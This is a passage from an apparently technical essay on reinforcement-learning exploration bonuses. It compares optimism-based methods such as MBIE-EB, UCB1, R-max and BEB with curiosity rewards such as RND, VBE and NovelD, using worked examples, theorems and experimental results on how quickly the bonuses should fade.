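where p̂ holds the frequencies the agent has observed and V(s′) is the value it assigns to the next state. Suppose the robot has seen the gate open 80 percent of the time and considers anything from 70 to 90 percent plausible. If being in the far orchard is worth 3.7 more than being in the near one, the bonus for crossing is 0.1 × 3.7 = 0.37. Once the robot knows that the true figure is 80 percent, only one value is plausible and the bonus is zero. The robot may still cross, but only because of the apples it now knows are there.

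Suppose a robot has the same information and a count bonus of 10/√n. An empty shed stands next to the far orchard's trees, and looking into it takes one step and yields nothing. The robot has picked apples there 10,000 times and has never looked into the shed. Picking is worth 3.1, from 3 kilograms of apples and a bonus of 0.1. The nth look into the shed is worth 10/√n, which is more than 3.1 for the first ten looks. The robot therefore looks into the shed ten times and gives up 30 kilograms of apples, although it already knew the shed was empty.

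A bonus for information gain gives the same result in this test as one based on a confidence interval. If the agent is already certain of the truth, no observation can change its beliefs, so it earns no bonus for exploring. The test therefore separates bonuses that depend on what the agent knows from those that depend on what it has done, not optimism from curiosity.

| Basis of the bonus | Once the agent knows the true model | Reason |
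|---|---|---|
| Confidence set | Exploration stops | Only one model is still plausible |
| Information gain | Exploration stops | Nothing can change the agent's beliefs |
| Prediction error | Exploration stops only where outcomes are certain | A true model can't predict chance events |
| Visit count | Exploration continues until the counts rise | A count records visits, not knowledge |
| RND error | Exploration continues until the predictor has trained on the new observations | The predictor learns only from observations |

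Before it knew what was in the shed, the information-gain agent would have looked inside just to find out, even if it had been sure there were no apples. The fact that it stops once it knows therefore doesn't mean it was exploring for apples.

In *Exploration Driven by an Optimistic Bellman Equation*, Tosatto, D'Eramo and colleagues build a similar condition into an algorithm. Their agent keeps an ensemble of value estimates and combines them with a soft maximum, which lies between their average and the highest of them. The amount by which the soft maximum exceeds the average acts as a bonus. If two estimates of the next state's value are 26 and 30, then with a discount of 0.9 and a moderate degree of optimism (0.5 in their formula), the bonus is about 0.72. If both estimates are 28, the bonus is zero and the agent follows the ordinary Bellman equation. But agreement is only a stand-in for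 knowledge, since the estimates can agree and still be wrong. With neural networks, the bonus may also fail to reach zero. Tosatto and colleagues derive the method from optimism but also call its bonus a "well-principled type of intrinsic motivation".

### The Garden of Eden

*The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) presents an algorithm that fits both descriptions. The agent starts with a model that records one imaginary attempt at every action, each leading to a "Garden of Eden" state that pays R_max at every step forever. R-max uses the same fictitious state, but here each real attempt at an action lowers the garden's probability in the model. After N attempts, the garden is one of N + 1 recorded outcomes, so the model gives it a probability of 1/(N + 1).

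Let V_max be the value of the garden, which is R_max/(1 − γ). Let m be the average value of the real outcomes, where each outcome counts the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that followed. The estimated value of the action is then

Q = (N · m + V_max) / (N + 1)

Multiplying both sides by N + 1 and moving one Q to the right gives N · Q = N · m + V_max − Q. Dividing by N gives

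Q = m + (1/N)(V_max − Q)

The second formula replaces the garden with an exploration bonus of (1/N)(V_max − Q). Suppose the garden is worth V_max = 50 and the real outcomes have averaged 30 over N = 4 attempts. The first formula gives (4 × 30 + 50)/5 = 34. In the second, the bonus is (50 − 34)/4 = 4, which gives the same value, 30 + 4 = 34.

We can therefore describe the agent either as pursuing only task reward but believing in a paradise that doesn't exist, or as having an accurate record of its experience and receiving a bonus for trying unfamiliar things. Both accounts give the same values and hence the same choices, so we can't tell which is right by watching the agent.

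The accounts differ on what happens when someone gives the agent complete knowledge of the task. Replacing its whole model with the true one stops exploration, because the garden is an entry in the old model and is removed with it. If only the average m is replaced with its true value, the bonus remains, because it also depends on N. The outcome therefore depends on which part of the program the engineer treats as the agent's knowledge.

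The garden's value is so large that it is hard to regard as a sincere belief. A bonus that shrinks like 1/N eventually falls below any margin that shrinks like 1/√N, so it can't keep the agent optimistic forever. Szita and Lőrincz get round this by making the garden so valuable that the bonus stays above the margin until the margin is small enough to ignore. Suppose a safe margin is 20/√N and errors below 1 are tolerable. A garden worth 400 gives a bonus of about 400/N, which is at least as large as the margin until N reaches 400, when both equal 1. They prove that the agent then behaves near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. But the proof requires an R_max far above the largest reward available in the real world, so the agent has to expect a reward that its designers know is impossible.

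In their experiments, they chose R_max by a coarse search instead. In RiverSwim, where an agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward, the search gave 2,000, although the best single step paid 10,000. The algorithm collected an average of 3.20 million points in 5,000 steps, against 3.09 million for MBIE-EB and 3.01 million for R-max. In SixArms, a task with six slot machines that lead to different payoff states, the scores were 10.0, 9.5 and 2.8 million, in the same order. But an R_max tuned for the best score works like the weight on a curiosity reward, because it is no longer an estimate of anything.

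### Switching exploration off

An agent can also keep its estimates of task reward separate from its reasons to explore. Szita and Lőrincz do this with two value functions. Qʳ adds up the real rewards, and Qᵉ adds up only the rewards the agent expects from the imaginary Garden of Eden state. The agent picks the action with the highest Qʳ + Qᵉ, or more generally Qʳ + κQᵉ, where κ is a weight that designers often lower on a schedule. Setting κ to zero ends exploration at the next step, without the agent having to relearn anything.

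The separation also solves a problem with optimistic initial values, an older technique in which the agent starts with very high value estimates and lowers them with experience. If the agent has a model, each application of the Bellman equation replaces some of the initial optimism with the model's own predictions, so enough computation erases the optimism even if the agent has learned nothing new. Optimism that comes from a garden inside the model shrinks only with real visits, however much the agent computes. And because Qʳ is separate, giving the garden a very high value doesn't inflate the estimates of task reward.

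However, setting κ to zero doesn't immediately give the best policy for the task, because Qʳ in this algorithm estimates the task reward the agent will collect if it keeps choosing by the combined values. If the robot's exploration would take it into sheds beyond the gate, Qʳ for crossing is already lower because of the apples it would lose there. To remove that effect, the agent must recompute its values with κ at zero. Tosatto and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating task values as if the agent will later choose the best actions for the task alone.

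A single network trained on r_task + β · r_intrinsic has no such switch. Its values combine task reward with novelty, and setting β to zero changes only the rewards it receives from then on. Further training would gradually correct the inflated values, but if training has ended, they stay inflated and the agent could go on visiting places for a bonus that no longer exists.

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, trained two policies on the same data. An exploring policy gathered the data and learned from the task reward plus a curiosity bonus, while a second policy learned from the task reward alone. In one experiment they trained the exploring policy on only the curiosity bonus. In DeepSea, a grid in which the agent must turn right at every step to reach a prize, the exploring policy never scored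 well, but the second policy solved the task using its data. A policy can therefore learn from data gathered out of curiosity without behaving curiously itself.

In their Hallway task, the agent has to walk to a goal and stay there. Most policies trained on the summed reward learned to reach the goal but then paced between it and the neighbouring cell. The pacing could be a habit left over from the bonus, but some of the policies trained on task reward alone did the same. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the small penalty for standing still kept the agents from discovering that staying at the goal is rewarded. With a count bonus and the same learning algorithm, separating the policies raised the average return from −0.33 to 0.55 in a Hallway task with the goal 30 cells away, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.42 in a DeepSea grid of 20 rows.

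Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, found that the bonuses used in practice remain large throughout training and bias the final policy towards exploring. They therefore used an RND bonus to collect data, then trained a new policy from scratch on all the data with only the task reward. This improved the average performance of two existing algorithms by 26 and 14 percent on simulated robot-hand and kitchen tasks. It improved a third algorithm's performance by 165 percent on two locomotion tasks with rare rewards. Removing the bonus may not account for all of the gain, because training a new policy from scratch also avoids overfitting to the earliest experience.

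Both experiments compare an exploring policy with one that never received the bonus. They show that a bonus can distort behaviour while the policy is receiving it, but not that the distortion continues after the bonus is removed. One could test this by removing the bonus and measuring how long the exploring policy keeps exploring, with and without further training.

### Actions the agent has never tried

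The belief and reward accounts of the Garden of Eden differ when the agent has never tried an action, even if nobody tells it anything. An agent can have a belief about an action before trying it, but it can receive a reward only afterwards. The formulas reflect this when N, the number of times the agent has tried the action, is zero. The formula with the garden gives the action the maximum value, V_max, while the formula with the bonus divides by zero.

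Algorithms that use tables close this gap by starting every value high. Strehl and Littman start MBIE-EB's action values at 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy could earn when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A neural network usually starts with outputs near zero, which is the lowest possible value if rewards are never negative. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) shows the consequence in an example with one state and two actions, where left gives a reward of 0.1 and right gives a reward of 1. Both estimates start at zero, so the agent's first choice is random. If it goes left, the estimate for left rises above zero, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate never tries right.

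A reward bonus makes this worse. Suppose the bonus is 0.5/√n and each new reward replaces the old estimate. After the agent first tries left, its estimate for left is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Its estimate for right is still 0, because it gets no bonus for an action it hasn't tried. The bonus for left then shrinks, but the estimate for left never falls below 0.1, so the agent goes left forever.

Starting the network with high outputs doesn't reliably solve the problem. Rashid and colleagues set ten small networks to output 3 everywhere and trained them on a few data points, after which the networks gave widely different outputs where they had no data. Updating one entry in a table leaves the others alone, but updating a network can change its estimate for an action the agent has never taken.

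Their method, OPIQ, short for Optimistic Pessimistically Initialised Q-Learning, therefore keeps the optimism outside the network:

Q⁺(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C / (N(s,a) + 1)^M

C sets the size of the added term and M sets how quickly it shrinks. Adding 1 to the count lets the formula work for an action the agent has never tried. In the two-action example, let C and M both be 2. After one try of left, its value is 0.1 + 2/4 = 0.6, while right has 0 + 2/1 = 2, so the agent tries right. Right then has 1 + 2/4 = 1.5. Its value never falls below 1, which is more than left's 0.6, so the agent keeps choosing right, the better action.

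OPIQ uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to estimate the value of the next state during training, so an untried action also raises the estimated value of the states that lead to it. It also adds an ordinary count bonus to the reward. In the tabular case, Rashid and colleagues prove a regret bound for this combination and show that without either the optimistic choice of actions or the reward bonus, regret can grow in proportion to time.

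Rashid and colleagues tested OPIQ on a maze in which the agent saw an image and received a reward only at the goal. OPIQ was the only method in the main comparison that found the goal. A variant of OPIQ that differed from the standard count-bonus agent only in using Q⁺ to choose actions also found it, so optimism about untried actions made the difference. A variant without the reward bonus did worse than the other variants, although in theory the agent doesn't need one in a world without randomness. They suggest that the reward bonus makes the learning problem easier. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards, OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms in a quarter of the usual training time, significantly more than competing methods of 2020.

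OPIQ still needs counts. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) replaces them with prediction errors. In its method, VBE, one network learns to imitate a fixed random network, as in RND. The random network assigns an arbitrary value to every state and action. When the agent chooses an action, it adds the size of the learning network's error for each action to that action's task value. An untried action usually has a large error, so it gets a large bonus before the agent first tries it. With several pairs of networks, the bonus is the largest of their errors.

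Unlike RND's predictor, the second network never trains on f's values directly. For each step, it receives an artificial reward

r_f = f(s,a) − γ · f(s′,a′)

and learns the discounted sum of these rewards, just as the main network learns the value of task rewards. Suppose f assigns 4 to crossing and 2 to picking in the far orchard. The artificial reward for crossing and then picking is 4 − 0.9 × 2 = 2.2, and the value of crossing is 2.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 4, which is f's own value. In a longer sequence, every later term cancels in the same way. The second network can therefore learn f exactly, and the bonus can shrink to zero. Until then, an error about picking in the far orchard also causes an error about crossing, so the bonus draws the agent towards places several steps away.

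Wahab and colleagues tested this in DeepSea with the task reward removed. On a grid with 50 rows, VBE visited all 1,275 reachable states within 10,000 episodes. RND, used as a reward bonus with its own value function, largely stopped finding new states early. A version of VBE that trained directly on f's values explored more than RND but less than full VBE, probably because its bonus faded too quickly. VBE also learned fastest in four small tasks with rewards. In six Atari games with three runs each, its advantage over RND mostly disappeared. The two performed alike in several games, and RND was slightly ahead in Pitfall.

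An agent using VBE rates untried actions highly without believing that they will bring task reward. Its bonus measures errors in predicting arbitrary numbers, and it drives exploration even when there is no task. Wahab and colleagues avoid calling the result an upper confidence bound because they can't be sure it is valid. If someone told this agent everything about its world, the second network would still have to learn f, so the agent would keep exploring.

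### A reward that is also an upper bound

VBE adds its bonus to the value estimate, where optimism usually puts it, but the bonus isn't a belief about the task. MBIE-EB poses the opposite problem. It adds β/√n inside the Bellman equation, exactly where a designer would add a curiosity reward, and yet Strehl and Littman prove that it is optimistic. With high probability, its value estimates never fall below the true optimal values if

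β = 1/(1 − γ) · √(ln(2 · S · A · m / δ) / 2)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, m is the largest number of visits the agent uses for each action, and δ/2 is the allowed probability of failure. For two states, two actions, m = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this gives a β of about 24. After 100 visits the bonus is still 2.4, although no real reward exceeds 1. As a payment for novelty this would be absurdly generous. It is that large because it has to cover every error the agent could plausibly make about all its future rewards.

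The objection to the distinction is therefore that one term can be both a belief and a reward. Neu and Pike-Burke strengthen this objection. They study a class of agents that plan in the most favourable plausible world, and they prove, for tables of states, that every agent in this class has an exact equivalent that plans with the observed frequencies and adds a bonus. Any such belief can be rewritten as a reward, so a term's position in the code doesn't settle which of the two it is.

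A defender of the distinction can reply that it depends on what makes the bonus change. In Neu and Pike-Burke's equivalent, the bonus is still calculated from the set of plausible worlds, and it disappears when that set shrinks to the true one, however the agent got the knowledge. MBIE-EB's visit count is only a stand-in for the size of that set. If another robot gave the agent an accurate map of the orchards, the counts would stay the same, and MBIE-EB would keep giving bonuses for visits from which the agent could learn nothing.

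## Does it matter how quickly the bonus fades?

Even the robot with the accurate map wouldn't collect large count bonuses forever, because each visit makes the next bonus smaller. The speed of this fading determines which guarantees an agent can have, but fast and slow fading don't correspond to the two traditions. This counts against the view that optimism and curiosity differ only in annealing, which means reducing the weight of a bonus over time, either by a set schedule or by the bonus's own formula. On that view, a "principled" bonus is a curiosity reward that fades at the right speed.

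### Two rates of decay

The most common count bonuses are β/√n and β/n, where n is the number of visits. With β = 1 they compare as follows.

| Visits | Bonus 1/√n | Bonus 1/n | Total paid so far, 1/√n | Total paid so far, 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 198.5 | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,998.5 | 14.4 |

Added up over n tries, a 1/√n bonus grows roughly like 2√n and a 1/n bonus like the logarithm of n, so both totals grow without limit. The difference in how quickly the bonuses fade still affects behaviour. Suppose an agent already knows that one option is worth 0.05 less than a familiar alternative, whose own bonus is now negligible. A 1/√n bonus makes up for the shortfall until the agent has tried the worse option 400 times, while a 1/n bonus does so for only 20 tries.

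Neither 1/n nor 1/√n is specific to curiosity or to optimism. Burda and colleagues note that earlier work on novelty had used both rates. The agent in *Reward Augmentation in Reinforcement Learning for Testing Distributed Systems* (2024) receives no task reward, so it is purely curious, and its novelty reward is 1/n. MBIE-EB, the standard optimism bonus, fades more slowly, as 1/√n. We would expect the reverse if curiosity were simply optimism that fades too slowly.

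The margin in UCB1, √(2 ln t / n), doesn't fade steadily, because it grows with the total number of pulls, t, while the agent neglects a machine. If machine B in the earlier example stayed at 20 pulls, its margin would grow from 0.68 after 100 total pulls to 0.96 after 10,000 and 1.18 after a million.

Exploration therefore never quite ends, but it becomes rare. If a machine's average is 0.3 below the best, and we ignore the best machine's small bonus, UCB1 keeps returning to the worse machine until n, its number of pulls, reaches about 22 ln t. It pulls that machine about 51 more times between the 10,000th step and the 100,000th, and another 51 between the 100,000th and the millionth. With a plain 1/√n bonus, without the logarithm, the agent would pull the worse machine only 11 times, then return only if its estimate of the better machine fell.

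### What a faster rate gives up

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, worked out what an agent gains and loses when its bonus fades like 1/n. They compared it with the Bayes-optimal agent, the ideal planner from earlier that takes all its possible future beliefs into account. The Bayes-optimal agent values an attempt at the gate partly for what it will learn about the gate and can use later, so it explores as much as its prior makes worthwhile in the time available.

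Their algorithm, Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), is much simpler. It plans H steps ahead, using the average of its current beliefs, and adds a bonus:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s,a) + β/(1 + n(s,a)) + Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ]

P is the average transition probability under the agent's beliefs, V(s′) is the value with one fewer step to go, and n includes the imaginary observations that make up the prior. The agent treats its beliefs as fixed while it plans.

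The 1/n rate comes from how much one observation can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the robot's beliefs are equivalent to having seen ten attempts at the gate, eight of them successful, so it puts the chance of success at 0.8. Another success would raise this to 9/11 (0.818), and another failure would lower it to 8/11 (0.727). In general, one observation changes the probabilities of all the outcomes by a total of at most 2/(1 + n). With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent can earn at most H in H steps. Kolter and Ng use these facts to show that a bonus of 2H²/(1 + n) covers everything the Bayes-optimal agent could gain by updating its beliefs. BEB's values are therefore never lower than that agent's, which makes BEB optimistic relative to the Bayes-optimal agent, though not necessarily relative to the best policy in the true world.

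Theorem 1 turns this into a guarantee. Set β to 2H² and stop updating the beliefs about an action once its count exceeds 4H³/ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, BEB's value is within ε of the Bayes-optimal agent's on all but

O( (S · A · H⁶ / ε²) · log(S · A / δ) )

steps, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and O hides a constant factor. The usual PAC-MDP bounds of the time grew like S² · A · H⁶ / ε³, apart from logarithms. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 times as many steps. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Kolter and Ng point out, because BEB has an easier target. It only has to match an agent that shares its prior, and that agent can be wrong about the world.

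MBIE-EB's bonus covers a different quantity, the error in the agent's estimate. After ten attempts at the gate, the typical error in an estimate of 0.8 is about 0.13, while one more attempt can move the estimate by at most 0.07. After 1,000 attempts, the typical error is 0.013, but one more attempt can move the estimate by only 0.0008. The error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of attempts, and the possible change shrinks as 1/n, so an agent can still be noticeably wrong when it has almost nothing to learn from its next attempt.

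Theorem 2 covers any algorithm whose bonus is at most β/nᵖ, for a fixed β and a power p above 1/2. For each such algorithm, there is a world in which, with probability above 15 percent, it falls short of the best policy by more than some fixed amount on an unlimited number of steps. The algorithm is therefore not PAC-MDP.

The proof needs only two slot machines. Machine A pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, but the agent doesn't know this probability. Machine B always pays a known amount slightly below 3/4, say 0.71. Suppose A's bonus is 1/n after n pulls of A, so after 25 pulls it is 0.04. If A has paid out 16 times or fewer, its average is at most 0.64 and its value with the bonus at most 0.68, so the agent prefers B. The probability of such a bad run is about 15 percent. Pulling B gives the agent no information about A and leaves A's bonus at 0.04, so the agent never returns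 to A and loses 0.04 per pull on average. If it had given up on A before the 25th pull, it would be stuck in the same way.

With a 1/√n bonus, A would still have a margin of 0.2 after 25 pulls. The agent would switch only if A had paid out 12 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.3 percent.

A larger β only delays the problem for a 1/n bonus. The typical error in A's average is 0.43/√n, so any bonus that falls faster than 1/√n eventually becomes smaller than the error from an ordinary run of bad luck. Kolter and Ng prove this for every bonus of the form β/n^p with p above 1/2, using Slud's inequality, which sets a minimum on the probability of such runs. Over unlimited time, the error from some run would eventually exceed even a fixed multiple of 1/√n. This is why UCB1 includes ln t, and why the theoretical β for MBIE-EB contains the logarithm of the largest number of visits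 the algorithm uses.

The Bayes-optimal agent isn't PAC-MDP either, and may never find the best policy for the world it is in. By its own standard, it is right to stop pulling A when it expects a few more pulls to lose more reward than they will gain within its horizon. The right rate of decay therefore depends on the agent's goal. A 1/n bonus suits an agent meant to do well given its prior and the time it has, while a 1/√n bonus suits one that has to find a near-best policy whatever the world is like.

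Both goals concern task reward, not curiosity. In a table of states, the information-gain reward falls like 1/n, as BEB does, so both fade faster than MBIE-EB. Since BEB and MBIE-EB are both optimism bonuses, this difference doesn't separate the two traditions, although it seemed to earlier.

Kolter and Ng also tested the rates in a chain of five states with two actions, where the agent did the opposite of what it chose one time in five. They averaged results over 500 trials of 5,000 steps and used the best β they could find for each method, which was 2.5 for both. BEB earned more than MBIE-EB because it explored less. With H = 6, the theorem would have required β = 72 for BEB, far more than the value that worked best in practice. They stress that a test this small isn't a rigorous evaluation, and add that getting stuck on a worse policy was not a large concern in this chain.

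The prior mattered more than how quickly the bonus fades. A weak prior made little difference, but a strong and wrong one hurt BEB because BEB counts the prior's imaginary observations as experience. A prior worth 25 observations cuts the first bonus from about 2.5 to 0.1, so an agent that starts with a wrong model also has little incentive to explore.

### A 1/N bonus with a guarantee

Theorem 2 seems to contradict the guarantee that Szita and Lőrincz proved for their Garden of Eden agent, whose bonus falls like 1/N.

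Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they fix the bonus size and the required accuracy in different orders. Kolter and Ng start with any bonus size β and then find a world and an accuracy at which the agent fails. For a 1/n bonus, the permanent loss in their proof is about 0.047/β per pull, so a larger bonus reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Szita and Lőrincz start with any required accuracy and then make the bonus large enough to guarantee it. If the safe margin is β/√N and the permitted error is ε, their proof requires the reward in the "Garden of Eden" state to be at least β²/ε per step.

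That accuracy requires a much larger bonus. In the earlier example, with a safe margin of 20/√N and errors below 1 allowed, a garden worth 400 was enough. If only errors below 0.1 are allowed, the garden has to be worth 4,000, and its bonus stays above the margin until N reaches 40,000. By then the 1/N bonus adds up to about 44,700, while the margin adds up to about 8,000. A bonus that fades faster can therefore cause more exploration than one that fades slowly, if it starts high enough.

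Szita and Lőrincz print the MBIE-EB bonus as α/N, but the original is β/√n. Kolter and Ng include the square root, as does *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Without it, MBIE-EB would fall under Theorem 2 and lose the guarantee it is known for.

### Bonuses that grow, restart or fade by themselves

So far the world has stayed the same, so old evidence has been as good as new. When the world changes, there is a case for a bonus that grows. According to Amin and colleagues, the first exploration algorithm to use a bonus was Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+, from the early 1990s. Lecture slides by Machado give its reward as

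r + κ√τ

where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that transition and κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.1, the bonus for crossing to the far orchard is 1 after 100 steps away and 2 after 400. It vanishes when the robot crosses and then starts growing again. Sutton tested the method in two small mazes, one in which the known route closes and one in which a shorter route opens. In both, Dyna-Q+ collected more reward than versions of the algorithm without the bonus.

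This kind of growth can follow from uncertainty. If the far orchard's yield moves up or down by 0.1 kilograms at random at every step, the changes partly cancel, and the typical total change after τ steps is 0.1√τ, which is the Dyna-Q+ bonus with κ = 0.1. In a changing world, therefore, an optimism bonus that faded for good would be a mistake. Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, systematically derived bonuses from a statistical model of an uncertain world, which they applied to mazes with movable barriers. But √τ doesn't suit every kind of change. Uncertainty about whether a gate is open or closed can't exceed even odds, whereas the Dyna-Q+ bonus grows without limit.

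Other bonuses start afresh. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, distinguish global bonuses, which compare a state with everything the agent has ever seen, from episodic ones, which compare it only with the current episode. E3B is episodic. Once its features have stopped changing, the same walk earns the same bonus in the ten-thousandth episode as in the first. NovelD combines the two ideas:

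bonus = max( w(new) − c · w(old), 0 ), on the first visit in the episode only

Here w is the RND novelty of an observation, which fades over the agent's lifetime, and c is a constant. If c is 0.5 and the agent steps from a place with novelty 0.2 to one with novelty 0.6, it receives a bonus of 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. It receives nothing if it returns to the second place in the same episode. In a new episode, it can receive a bonus there again, but a smaller one.

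Malegaonkar and colleagues tested both bonuses, E3B and NovelD, in MysteryPath, a grid with an invisible path. A wrong step sends the agent back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. When the agent was rewarded only for success, E3B raised the success rate of one memory network, RetNet, from 16 to 56 percent, and NovelD raised it to 53 percent. When the agent also received a small reward for each step of progress, RetNet reached 75 percent without a bonus. Adding E3B lowered its success rate to 61 percent, while with NovelD it was 78 percent.

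Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the damage to E3B giving a bonus at every step, which interferes with the equally frequent task reward. They say NovelD does less damage because it gives a bonus only for first visits. The experiment shows that a bonus that doesn't fade can help in one version of a task and hurt in another, even though the world to explore is the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of restarting, since both bonuses restart.

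A bonus based on information gain needs no decay schedule, because it fades when there is nothing left to learn. "On Efficient Bayesian Exploration" proves this for worlds in which the next state is an unknown function of state and action plus random noise. If the agent's prior doesn't rule out the true function, and enough data can distinguish that function from the alternatives, the agent's beliefs concentrate on it and information gain goes to zero. Each policy's value with the bonus then converges to its value for the task alone. A bonus that persists, as prediction error can, may leave a trained agent with a worse policy.

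The speed depends on how hard the world is to learn. For one common type of model, the paper gives a rate of

n^(−1/(2 + d/a))

where n counts all the agent's observations, d is the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and a measures how smooth the unknown function is. With d = 4 and a = 2 the rate is n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 observations. With d = 12 it is n^(−1/8), or 0.32. The same curiosity reward can therefore fade faster than an optimism bonus in a table of states and very slowly in another setting.

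These results assume that the agent keeps collecting data, but do not show that it will. Theorem 2 shows that an agent following a 1/n bonus can stop exploring too soon.

### Weights set from outside

Designers can also make any bonus fade by shrinking its weight. If fading were the only difference between optimism and curiosity, a line of code could turn one into the other. The practical difficulty is choosing the schedule for shrinking the weight.

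Schäfer and colleagues measured how sensitive agents are to the bonus's weight and to how quickly it fades. They tried nine weights between 0.01 and 100. To vary the speed of fading, they changed how much each visit added to a state's count, from 0.01 to 100, for count-based bonuses, and the predictor's learning rate for prediction-based ones. In their Hallway task, agents learned little with very large or very small weights, and a small change could decide whether an agent learned at all. Bonuses that faded slowly disrupted training, while those that faded quickly had too little effect.

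For count bonuses, however, this test can't fully separate how quickly the bonus fades from how large it is. If counts start at zero and each visit adds c, the bonus after n visits is 1/√(cn), which is the ordinary bonus divided by √c. So adding 100 per visit has the same effect as cutting the bonus's weight to a tenth.

Separating the two policies, a method called Decoupled RL (DeRL), made the results less dependent on these settings. In a small DeepSea grid, two of the three versions came close to the best possible return at almost every weight. In some harder tasks, DeRL needed up to 40 percent fewer episodes than the best ordinary methods to reach high returns. But the task policy has to learn from another policy's choices, and this can fail. The version based on deep Q-learning averaged −0.13 in an easy Hallway task, where an ordinary agent with a count bonus and a different learning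 algorithm averaged 0.85. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the two policies become too different. Penalizing this difference made returns steadier in the two tasks where they tried it.

A schedule can also respond to the agent's progress. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, require the curious policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy trained for the task alone. Nobody knows that best policy in advance, so their method, EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), trains a task-only policy alongside the curious one and compares them. The curious policy maximises

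(1 + α) · r_task + r_intrinsic

where r_intrinsic is an RND reward. If the curious policy earns less task reward than its partner, α rises and curiosity counts for less. If it earns more, α falls. At α = 0 the two rewards have equal weight, and at α = 4 the task reward counts five times as much.

Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO in a small maze with a goal at the top and randomly placed dots along a corridor at the bottom. The dots changed position every episode, so they stayed novel and often distracted an agent with an ordinary RND bonus. With EIPO, α fell for the first half million steps, levelled off when the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

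They then compared the methods on 61 Atari games by the probability that a run with one method scores higher than a run with another. Against an agent with task reward only, an ordinary RND agent had a probability of 0.49, no better than chance, and EIPO had 0.65. Against an RND agent whose bonus faded linearly, EIPO had 0.59. The linear schedule did beat a constant weight, so fading helps on average. But in some games α fell late in training, giving curiosity more weight. In Carnival, the agent's score jumped near the end, just as this happened, while a schedule that only fades would have given curiosity less weight.

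The evidence is weaker for the games that most need exploration. In those games, EIPO averaged 436 on a scale relative to the task-only agent, against 427 for a well-tuned RND agent, and both figures had very wide margins of error. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when it used a different curiosity reward. EIPO makes exploration serve the task, as optimism is supposed to, without changing what the curiosity reward measures.

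Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used four evolutionary algorithms to search for reward schedules. The two tasks were grid worlds with keys and locked doors. The agent always received its full task reward, plus three small rewards: one for causing any change, a novelty reward of 1/√N, and one for being close to the goal. A schedule had 15 numbers, five for each small reward, which set how that reward's weight changed during training. Each algorithm ran for 15 generations of up to 12 schedules. To score a schedule, the program trained a new agent with it and measured only the agent's task reward. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then retrained agents from ten random starting points with each algorithm's best schedule.

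| Schedule | Average return, DoorKey | Average return, KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved by L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved by xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Hand-set, equal weights | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-set, change then novelty then closeness | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-set, reverse order | 0 | 0.628 |

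Every evolved schedule gave novelty the largest weight at first, which fits the usual advice to explore early, but the schedules differed later in training. In DoorKey, three of the four still gave novelty the largest weight at the end, while the most successful one switched to closeness in the last third of training. The hand-set schedules put the motives in a plausible order, but they mostly scored zero and did worse than using no bonus.

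The gains from evolving the schedules are less certain than the failures of the hand-set ones. In DoorKey, most of the improvements were smaller than the variation in returns between starting points, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba reports no significance tests because ten runs may be too few. The search also tested every schedule from a single starting point, which may explain why two of the KeyCorridor schedules scored zero from seven of the ten starting points. In KeyCorridor, no algorithm improved on its first generation, so the best schedule there was the best of the first dozen candidates.

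## Does optimism leave alone what cannot matter to the task?

A schedule changes how much an agent explores, but the agent also has to choose what to explore, and the two traditions seem to differ here too. An optimistic agent should try only what might still be the best way to do its task, while a curious agent tries whatever it knows little about. If this is right, optimism, unlike curiosity, limits exploration to what could matter to the task, and nobody has to set that limit by hand.

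### Two options after a thousand steps

Suppose an agent has taken 1,000 steps. Option A has given an average reward of 0.8 over 900 tries, and option B has given 0.2 over 100. UCB1 adds √(2 ln 1000 / n) to each average, where n is the number of times that option has been tried, so A's index is 0.8 + 0.124 = 0.924 and B's is 0.2 + 0.372 = 0.572. The agent picks A. An agent that follows only a count bonus of 1/√n compares 0.033 for A with 0.1 for B, and picks B.

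The agent knows less about B than about A. If every try gives a reward of either 1 or 0, the typical error in B's average is 0.04, against 0.013 for A. But B's average would have to be wrong by about 0.6 for B to be as good as A, so there is almost no reason to check. If the averages stayed as they are, UCB1 would not return to B until about step 70 million. The agent with only the count bonus would try B 800 times in a row, until both options had 900 tries, and would give up 480 in reward.

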